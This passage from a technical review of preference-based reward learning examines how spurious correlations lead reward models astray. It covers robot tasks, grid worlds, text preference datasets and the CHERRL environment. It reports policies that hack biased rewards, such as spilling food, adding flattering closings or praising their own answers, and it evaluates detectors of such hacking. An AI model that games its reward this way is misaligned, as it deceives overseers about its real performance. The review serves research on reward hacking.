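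Hiding a cause of the reward reduced performance the most. When the reward model's input left out what happened to the food, success on Feeding fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling its contents. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information missing still succeeded 99% of the time. The robot therefore didn't need this information to feed the patient, but without it the reward model could not learn what the labels depended on. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment on the same task, so the results evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

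The reward model never learned Itch Scratching from the raw measurements, even with every input visible, perfect labels and no distractors. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

Collecting new comparisons during training did not fix the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training. The policies remained poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success by starting with a flawed reward written by a person and learning only a correction to it, from comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy. The training loss favours lowering the score of the bad behaviour over raising the score of the good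 one. On benchmarks with a known true reward, this method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

### Confusing Minigrid

In the robot tasks, the misleading correlations were a by-product of how the researchers made the recordings. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built misleading correlations into their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid. It has six small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal, goes to a door or fetches a key.

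In three of the tasks (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava), the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a sign that it has arrived. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will give a high score to an agent that never sets off. The training and test worlds are identical, so the error appears only when a policy exploits it. Chen and colleagues also limit low-return recordings to 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. This probably makes calm water a more reliable sign of arrival, since few recordings show the agent standing still in the wrong place.

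In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is misleading during training. With 90% probability, the goal in Lava-Position is in one particular cell, the correct door in Go to Door is in the upper wall, and the key in Fetch is yellow. These regularities disappear at test time.

Chen and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own method, IMPEC. It chooses the recordings whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, sorts them into a single order, and infers further preferences from that order. The table gives the average true return and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds.

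| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

The main text gives the p-values as 0.1 or less, but those for Fetch and Go to Door are higher. Only the p-value for Lava-Position is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Combining all six p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.005, so IMPEC probably helps on some of the tasks, but five runs are too few to establish which.

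The averages also don't show what happens in individual runs. According to Chen and colleagues, the methods differ mainly in how often a run learns the false goal. In a more informative experiment with 25 seeds, ordinary preference learning failed 6 times and IMPEC failed twice. The evidence is still weak, with a reported p-value of 0.082 (an exact test on the same counts gives 0.12). If the true failure rates were 24% and 8%, a researcher would need about 80 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only five runs, a method that fails 24% of the time has about a one in four chance of showing no failures.

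All the methods, including two other ways of choosing comparisons, failed on Go to Door, with average returns between 1.55 and 1.68. The reward models may have learned to favour the upper door, 600 comparisons may have been too few to learn the task, or policy training may have failed. A run with the correlation switched off, which takes one keyword in the benchmark's code, would help to separate these explanations, as would the third part of Tien and colleagues' test. Without such checks, it is unclear whether confounding caused the failures.

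Ordinary preference learning improved with more data. It still sometimes failed with six times as many preference pairs as IMPEC, but with ten times as many, its results varied no more than IMPEC's. The theory predicts this improvement when some pairs in the data contradict the cue.

### Adding reasons to preferences

Such pairs do not exist if the cue matches the preference every time. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper, studies this case and supplements each preference with a sentence that explains it.

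The main benchmark has four tasks in which a simulated arm picks up, pushes, places or pulls one of two cubes. The preferred recording always shows the arm handling the larger cube. In training, the larger cube is always red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing, and the colours swap at test time. Every preference comes with the reason "the cube is larger".

The method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector, a direction in the space where the reward model represents recordings. It then splits each recording's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, both of which contribute to the score. ReCouPLe trains the first part to predict the preference. The strict version also trains the remainder to give both recordings the same score, so that colour has no influence if it is in the remainder. A looser version only trains the first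 part to make more difference than the remainder.

The table shows accuracy after the colour swap, averaged over the four tasks. The reward models received either a camera image or a list of numbers that included each cube's size and colour.

| Reward model | Numbers | Images |
|---|---|---|
| One per task, no reasons | 80.6% | 32.3% |
| Shared across tasks, no reasons | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Shared, with reasons as an extra training target | 85.0% | 88.9% |
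| ReCouPLe, strict version | 87.8% | 98.5% |

Within one task, no training pair separates size from colour. The accuracies of 80.6% and 32.3% therefore mostly show which property the network learns more easily from each kind of input. On the pulling task with images, accuracy was only 5%, so the model relied almost entirely on colour.

Sharing one model across the tasks, without using any reasons, raised accuracy on image inputs from 32.3% to 70.5%. Red goes with the preferred cube in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour does not predict the preferred cube in all four. ReCouPLe improved accuracy further, by a large margin on image inputs but by only 1.4 points on numeric inputs. When the model was shared between just two tasks, picking and placing, ReCouPLe raised average accuracy on numeric inputs from 71% to 88%.

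The reasons in this benchmark are always correct and name exactly the feature that determines the true reward. The results show that ReCouPLe can use a correct reason better than a method that only adds it as a training target. They do not cover vague or mistaken reasons, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. ReCouPLe does not need a reason for every pair. Its accuracy on the picking task was 78% with reasons for a quarter of the pairs and 82% with reasons for all of them.

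In the harder experiment with blue and grey floors, described earlier, an ordinary reward model scored 23% and 11% on two tasks after the colours swapped, while the looser version of ReCouPLe scored 79% and 90%. The reasons there varied from pair to pair, but a program chose them from the components of the true reward, favouring those that contributed most to the preference.

A change of background tests resistance to a misleading cue only if the background is correlated with the preferred behaviour. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the lighting, appearance and backgrounds of robot videos while keeping the labelled recordings the same. Its new backgrounds lack that correlation, so good results show only that a method tolerates visual change.

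*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) also uses language to identify the relevant features, but learns from demonstrations instead of preferences. A robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Each of five features, such as distance from the laptop, can raise the true reward, lower it or have no effect, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible true rewards. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the reward model's 19 input numbers matter. Training then penalises the reward model if its score changes when the researchers add noise to the other inputs. An earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well.

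They also tested the method on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. They measured how much the learned score changes when noise is added to irrelevant inputs. A method trained to reduce that change should do well on this measure even if its reward is otherwise poor. A better check is to take the recording with the highest learned score and compare its true reward with the best available. The shortfall was 45% smaller than the earlier method's when a language model marked the inputs, and 59% smaller when the marks were correct.

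### Few features and fixed correlations

Training policies to completion exposed the spinning arm and the spoon behind the head, which the held-out preferences had not revealed. But the researchers chose the inputs by hand, and there are only 13 in Reacher and 40 in Feeding. With so few inputs, researchers can easily delete the irrelevant ones or ask a language model to mark them. A chat answer has no equivalent list of inputs, so success in these environments is weak evidence that the same remedies would work on text. For text, a language model with a planted bias can stand in for the imperfect reward.

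A method can also score well on a simulated benchmark by doing nothing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) guards against this in grid worlds and robot tasks with planted sources of false reward. In one world, pressing a cell unrelated to the goal gives 5 extra points. The study compares its method with a policy trained on the true reward and with a frozen policy that stops learning before it encounters the false reward. A method that avoids the false reward but does no better than the frozen policy has not learned anything useful.

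Another limitation is that Tien and colleagues, Confusing Minigrid and ReCouPLe don't show how strong a correlation has to be before the reward model fails. In Tien and colleagues' tasks, much of the correlation came from how they collected the recordings. This is realistic, because real datasets acquire correlations the same way, but it means nobody chose or varied the correlation's strength. Confusing Minigrid's shifted tasks use a correlation of 90%, and ReCouPLe's cubes use one of 100%.

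Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a benchmark with such a control, though their agents receive the true reward rather than learning it. A mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, and the researchers set the share of training mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If that share is 1%, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible return, so ordinary training may never correct it. Training that prioritized the mazes where the mouse does worst was more robust, though it did not always succeed.

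The same control is possible for preferences. Tien and colleagues' released code includes the recordings for Reacher and two other tasks, with the true reward at every time step. A researcher could select pairs from these recordings so that the faster arm is also the better one in 60%, 80% or 95% of the pairs, then train a policy at each percentage.

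## Preference datasets with a planted correlation in the text

Text datasets also let an experimenter choose how strong a correlation is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do this in one experiment by selecting pairs of answers so that two good qualities go together, and in another by controlling which labellers judge which prompts.

### Two qualities that both count

The answers in the first experiment come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated each answer from 0 to 5 on several criteria. The true reward is a quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differ in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two answers correlates with the gap in instruction following. The reward model is a small network that takes as input the output of Llama-3-8B,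 an open language model left unchanged during training. The training data include the texts and which answer won, but not the ratings.

They tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data, and on a shifted test in which one answer in every pair is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
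| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, shifted test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the top row would see almost no problem. At a correlation of 0.9, the two tests differ by 9.8 points, but this overstates the harm from the correlation because they differ by 4.8 points even without it. The shifted pairs are harder for any model, since the two ratings conflict and the answers are closer in true reward. The 6.7-point fall along the bottom row better measures the correlation's effect.

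Since both ratings count, the experiment tests whether a reward model weights them correctly. Suppose answer A is 2 points more truthful and answer B follows instructions 1 point better. B should score 0.25 higher, but a model that weights the two ratings equally scores A higher. This error is more like the robot's misuse of the spoon's position than a preference for long answers. The dataset has no planted irrelevant cue, so the results don't show whether the same reward model would rely on one.

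Even without any correlation, the reward model gets 31% of ordinary pairs wrong. A few of those pairs have random labels, because a 3-point lead in truthfulness exactly offsets a 1-point deficit in following instructions. Most of the remaining errors probably occur because a small network cannot extract the ratings accurately from Llama's fixed output. If so, more data alone would not solve the problem, because noisy measurement of one feature makes a correlated one useful, as explained earlier.

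The 0.6 column is the most realistic, since the correlation between the two ratings across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, but part of that figure may come from the AI rater. If a favorable overall judgment of an answer tends to raise both ratings, the ratings are more correlated than the qualities they are supposed to measure.

### Who judges which prompt

The second experiment uses HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judging helpfulness wrote ordinary requests and labellers judging harmlessness wrote provocative ones, as in the case described earlier. The confounder is the labeller's objective.

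Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control the strength of the correlation with ρ, the probability that the objective matches the kind of prompt. At ρ = 1 the training data are like the original dataset. At ρ = 0.5 the objective is unrelated to the kind of prompt, as if prompts had been assigned at random. Each training set has 30,000 pairs, half for each objective. The reward models are given the objective but no label for the kind of prompt.

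The experiment compares three designs, each of which takes the output of the same unchanged language model as input. The base model takes the objective as an extra input. The multihead model computes a shared summary of the answer and passes it to a separate scoring network for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the shared summary, while training also changes the summary to make those predictions fail. Because the objective and the kind of prompt are correlated in the training data, this should also remove information about the kind of prompt.

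| ρ | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

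A mismatched case is one where, for example, the model has to say which answer to an ordinary request is more harmless.

At ρ = 1, all three models score below 55% on mismatched cases, and their ranking reverses. Overlap fails at this setting because the training data contain no judgements on mismatched cases, and hiding the prompt type from the scoring networks cannot supply them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that both the separate scoring networks and the adversary make the model more robust to confounding. The table supports this only for the adversary. The multihead model's lead over the base model on mismatched cases is largest at ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding, and shrinks from 2.9 points there to 0.4 at ρ = 0.9. It looks like a better reward model in general, perhaps because the base model can easily neglect a single extra input. The adversary's additional gain grows from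 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 to 2.7 at ρ = 0.8 and 2.6 at ρ = 0.9, as one would expect if it reduced the effect of confounding.

### Judgements that no labeller made

The original labellers never judged the mismatched cases. The labels for these cases come from an extended version of the dataset in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe them as synthetic. They give the experimenter a known answer, but they may not match what a person with the other objective would have chosen.

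How reliable the labels are depends on what produced them. If a reward model trained on harmlessness judgements of provocative prompts labelled the ordinary requests, it had to generalize from one kind of prompt to the other, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. A general language model that can apply the ordinary meaning of "harmless" would label them more reliably, but would add its own biases. A reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpfulness half agreed with human picks on 72.6% of held-out pairs from that half. Labels from a model of that quality would contradict people more than a quarter of the time, even on prompts like those it was trained on.

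The synthetic labels also make the effect of ρ harder to interpret. At ρ = 1, every training label comes from a person. At ρ = 0.5, half of them are synthetic, and so are all the labels in the mismatched test. Lowering ρ therefore gives the reward model both the missing combinations and training labels from the same source as the mismatched test labels. The base model's rise from 54.9% to 60.0% could come from either. Its fall from 64.1% to 60.9% on matched cases may partly reflect the smaller number of human labels. Using one labeller for all the cases at every value of ρ would separate the two effects, but it would mean giving up the human labels.

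The experiment also makes the task easier by giving the reward models each labeller's objective. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both halves of HH-RLHF without that information, which is the ρ = 1 setting with the confounder hidden. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%.

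The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range should widen when the labellers' objectives conflict. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the two together. A low percentage can alert a developer that something unrecorded affects the labels, but it doesn't identify the cause. In another version of the method, judging answers by the low end of the range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

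### A stock phrase on the winning answer

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted an irrelevant cue in the same dataset by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They call this a sycophantic bias, although the phrase is only a stock opening and expresses no agreement with the user's beliefs.

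If the two placements are independent, the phrase appears only in the chosen answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When only one answer has the phrase, that answer is the chosen one 94% of the time. In the remaining 32% of pairs, both answers have the phrase or neither does. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase when only one has it, and guesses at random otherwise, matches 64 + 16 = 80% of the training labels. An ordinary reward model trained on the unaltered data matches 70.6% of held-out picks, so the phrase predicts these labels better than what such a model learns from the answers.

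In the altered test data, chosen and rejected answers each contain the phrase with 30% probability, so it doesn't help predict which answer was chosen. Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, two earlier methods called GoalRM and InfoRM, and their own method, CausalRM.

| Reward model | Trained and tested on unaltered data | Trained and tested on altered data | Change | Average change on four other datasets |
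|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 | −1.1 |

The ordinary model's accuracy fell by more than reliance on the phrase can explain. Exactly one answer has the phrase in 42% of test pairs. A model that relied only on the phrase in those pairs, and judged the other 58% as well as before, would score about 62%. The ordinary model scored 59.2%, so it must also have got worse at comparing answers when the phrase gave no guidance. Perhaps the phrase predicted so many of the training labels that the model learned less about quality. The starting point may also have contributed, because Yang and colleagues first trained the underlying language model to use the phrase in 80% of its own answers. A control with the phrase in equal shares of chosen and rejected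 answers would help distinguish these explanations.

CausalRM's small loss is harder to explain. The method splits the language model's summary of an answer into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. An adversary tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and training makes it fail. Another term in the training objective requires the two parts together to reproduce the whole summary. Because the phrase predicts the preference in the training data, these terms should push it out of the non-causal part and into the part that determines the score. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal part can hold, but that limit should exclude other information before the phrase, which takes one bit and predicts 80% of the labels.

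This is puzzling because Yang and colleagues tied the phrase to the label. As explained earlier, if a method ignores such a cue, something other than the comparisons must be responsible. The result may well be sound, but it is weak evidence that CausalRM can tell causes from correlations. It would also help to know how much each model's score changes when the phrase is added to an otherwise identical answer, because accuracy reflects this only indirectly.

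### Training on ties

Pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain a cue can also serve as training data. Moya and colleagues call this tie training, and the ties are the randomly labelled pairs described earlier. If the model's scores for the two answers in a tie differ by m, the expected loss is the average of −ln sigmoid(m) and −ln sigmoid(−m). This is 0.69 when m is zero and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the two scores together.

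In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues examine which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores its two items equally. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two scores, so the benefit grows with the size of that difference. One selection rule therefore scores a pool of candidate ties with a model trained on the ordinary comparisons and keeps those with the largest differences. Another rule, which takes more compute, estimates each tie's effect from gradients. In a linear model, where they could compute everything exactly, the predicted effects had an overall error of about 4%.

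Further experiments, on a neural network and on language models, each use three kinds of test data. The nuisance feature correlates with the better answer in the first, with the worse answer in the second, and with neither in the third. The third checks for overcorrection, because a model that had learned to penalize the feature would do well on the second but gain no advantage on the third.

The neural network takes as input 20 numbers that mix ten core and ten nuisance features, and it is trained on 5,000 comparisons. The labels depend only on a hidden quality score. Both groups of features are noisy readings of that score, and in the training data the nuisance features are as accurate as the core ones, so the network should use them to predict the training labels. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy was about 7.5 percentage points higher with 500 selected ties than with 500 random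 ties. When there was no correlation, accuracy was 73.8% with selected ties and 71.1% with random ties.

For the language-model experiments, the experimenters trained the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation on 5,000 comparisons. In the hotel task, the model must favour the better of two hotel profiles. A formula based on price, distance and star rating, plus random noise, determines which hotel is better. Seven other fields, such as lobby size and building age, don't affect the result but usually follow it in the training data. To make a tie, the experimenters copy these seven fields from a different hotel.

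The emoji task uses pairs from a safety dataset in which exactly one answer is safe, and the safe answer is always preferred. The experimenters insert between zero and eight blue diamonds into each answer, never the same number in both. The safe answer gets more diamonds in 95% of pairs, and a coin toss decides which answer gets more in the rest, so choosing the answer with more diamonds is correct 97.5% of the time. A tie pairs the safe answer with its diamonds against the same answer without them.

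| Ties added | Hotels: accuracy without correlation | Hotels: energy | Emojis: accuracy without correlation | Emojis: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 27.4 | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 5.1 | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| 500 with the largest score differences | 92.9% | 1.4 | 81.3% | 2.1 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.5 | 84.0% | 0.7 |

(The next part explains the energy columns.)

The reversed test shows larger effects. On hotels, accuracy was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ones. On emojis, accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties and 68.4% with 500 selected ones. The more resource-intensive selection rule did about as well as the other on hotels and worse on emojis. Selected ties also beat random ones with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, but this was a single run.

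Removing the reliance on diamonds with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%, because diamonds do predict the winner there. Accuracy on hotels stayed at about 98%. Price, distance and stars are nearly always enough to identify the winning hotel, because every pair differs by at least 5 points in value and the random noise in that value has a standard deviation of only 2.5. The hotel fields follow the full value, including the noise, which the profile never mentions, so they could in principle help in the few remaining cases.

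### Counterfactual energy

To measure reliance on a nuisance feature directly, Moya and colleagues use what they call the counterfactual energy. Take n answers, edit the nuisance feature of each one without changing its quality, and let mᵢ be the difference between the model's scores for the two versions of answer i. The energy is the mean of the squared differences:

E = (m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²) / n.

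A model that ignores the feature has an energy of zero. Squaring keeps the feature's positive effects on some answers' scores from cancelling its negative effects on others. The square root of the energy is a typical score difference, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability. On hotels, the energy of 27.4 without ties corresponds to a difference of 5.2, so the model would typically give one of two equally good hotels a more than 99% chance of being preferred. With 500 selected ties, the difference is about 1.2 and the probability is 76%.

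The measure needs only an edit that leaves quality unchanged, not a true reward, so it could show how much CausalRM's scores depend on the stock phrase. But it is a poor target on its own. A model that gives every answer the same score has zero energy, so the energy means little without a measure of accuracy. The measure also covers only the edited feature, so it would miss a reliance that had moved to another feature, the problem Lamparth and colleagues identified for fixed audits.

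The energy also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score quadruples the energy without changing any choice. This may explain an odd result on hotels. When Moya and colleagues added all 2,000 ties to a model they had already trained, instead of training from scratch, accuracy without the correlation rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the energy also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. They conclude that higher accuracy does not prove lower sensitivity to the edited fields. That is true of absolute sensitivity, but if the extra training increased the differences due to price and distance even more, the irrelevant fields would decide fewer cases.

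Comparisons between models have the same problem. Without ties, Qwen had a lower energy on hotels than Llama (22.2 against 27.4), but it also scored lower on the reversed test (12.7% against 30.5%). Dividing the energy by the mean squared score difference on ordinary comparisons would remove the effect of scale.

### How the designs compare

| Data | What goes together in training | Strength | Source of the correct answer |
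|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness and following instructions | Correlation from 0 to 0.9 | Formula applied to an AI model's ratings |
| HH-RLHF, objectives | Labeller's objective and kind of prompt | Match in 50% to 100% of cases | People for matched cases, synthetic labels for mismatched ones |
| HH-RLHF, stock phrase | Phrase and recorded winner | On 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers | People's picks |
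| Hotels | Seven irrelevant fields and the hotel's value | Fields follow the value with probability 85% | Formula with random noise |
| Emojis | Number of diamonds and safety | Safe answer has more in 97.5% of pairs | Safety annotations |

Only Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the strength of the correlation. Their adversary helps at ρ = 0.8 and slightly hurts at ρ = 1, so testing it at either value alone would have been misleading. The stock phrase and the diamonds each have a single, very strong setting. A method that works when the cue is right 97.5% of the time would probably work with a weaker cue too, but a method that fails there might still be useful at the strengths found in real data.

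The designs also differ in how much information the learner gets about the nuisance feature. Tie training uses the same edit that defines the feature, which in effect shows the learner what to ignore, while CausalRM gets no such information. CausalRM's loss of 1.7 points and the gains from ties therefore measure different things, and neither shows which method is better. The tie experiments are closer to the situation of a developer who has noticed that a model favors long answers, because that developer already knows the feature and only has to find a way to edit it.

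Such an edit is harder to find for length than for diamonds. Deleting a diamond leaves the text intact, but shortening an answer may remove something useful, so someone has to judge whether the two versions are equally good. According to a reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, if the best available judgement is only how good an answer looks after careful inspection, ties cannot improve a model beyond that standard. They can still reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

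None of these studies trains a policy on a reward model that learned from data with the planted correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar evaluate only the reward model. Yang and colleagues train policies in their main experiments, but use reward models that learned from unaltered data. Those experiments show why it matters to test the policy too, since reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. On mathematics problems, InfoRM's reward model was 66.1% accurate, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary one. The policy trained on InfoRM's reward model solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before either was used for training. Many of the InfoRM policy's solutions ended before giving a final answer in the required format.

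Direct preference optimisation trains a policy, so the hotel and emoji models could generate their own answers. Moya and colleagues test only which of two existing texts the models favour. An obvious and easy next experiment would be to run the emoji models on new prompts and count the diamonds in their answers.

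## Planted bias in a judge while a policy is trained

Experiments that train a policy on open-ended text need a true reward that can score new answers, and researchers have mostly used another language model as that reward.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever answer this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy to raise each one's score. The smaller model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the gold score.

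As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. One of their two methods was best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b·d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

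Human labels would have been too expensive for measurements like these. With the gold model, Gao and colleagues could measure when further optimisation starts to do harm, and how this depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. But they point out that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be correlated with each other, and any bias that the gold model shares with the small ones will go unnoticed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the truth and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those too.

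The gold score also does not show which feature the policy exploited. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from outputs unlike the reward model's training data, and give length as an example, but they did not plant a flaw whose effects they could track.

### A clean score plus a bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did plant one. Their environment, CHERRL, imitates training in which a language model grades each answer against written criteria. One judge gives an answer a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the policy is rewarded with

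training score = clean score + α × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, as in the main experiments, an answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature gets 0.9, and beats a plain answer with a clean score of 0.8.

The bias in CHERRL is part of the reward from the start, whereas the reward models in earlier sections learned theirs from confounded comparisons. CHERRL can therefore show how a policy responds to a biased reward, but not how a reward model becomes biased.

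The two datasets are VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. The four planted biases favour particular words, blessing phrases or other warm closings (tone), praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout (format). The favoured words are variants of "empower" in one dataset and closings such as "feel free to ask" in the other. Both judges are the language model Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Training uses GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

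### When hacking begins

Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking with two measurements. The first is the average gap between the training score and the clean score. The second is the share of answers with a training score of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, as detected by fixed text patterns. They smooth both measurements over five steps. Then, for each pairing of a gap threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) with a share threshold (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%), they find the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. The onset is the most common of the twelve resulting steps.

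The gap is α times the share of answers in which the second judge finds the feature, so with α = 0.5 the three thresholds correspond to shares of 16%, 20% and 24%. The second measurement adds less than it seems to, because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset produced hacking. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task.

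| Dataset and bias | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

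Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true one, but the onset rule doesn't require the clean score to have stopped rising. A policy that improved its answers and also added the feature would count as hacking. Wang and colleagues report that the clean score levelled off or fell in all six runs, but the benchmark scores are more mixed. The untrained policy scored 31.7 on the VerInstruct benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised these to 33.3 and 47.4. All six biased policies scored lower than the policy trained without a bonus, but on HealthBench the policies with the tone and word biases still scored slightly higher than the untrained policy.

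Known onsets can also be used to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs without seeing the clean score or the bonus. The better version's onset estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format bias accounted for 82 of those steps, though the estimate for it was still within the range in the table. Two simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of answers, missed three of the six runs. But hacking occurred in every run in this test, so a detector was not penalized for always raising an alarm. Including the two runs without hacking would have shown how often each detector raises a false alarm.

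### Why some biases appeared sooner

Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature that the bias favors already tends to occur in successful answers, because training then reinforces the two together. They count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. In the table, higher odds ratios tend to go with earlier onsets (rank correlation −0.83), but with only six runs the p-value is about 0.06, and the two lowest odds ratios both belong to self-praise. The ranges in the table come from changing the thresholds, not from repeating the runs.

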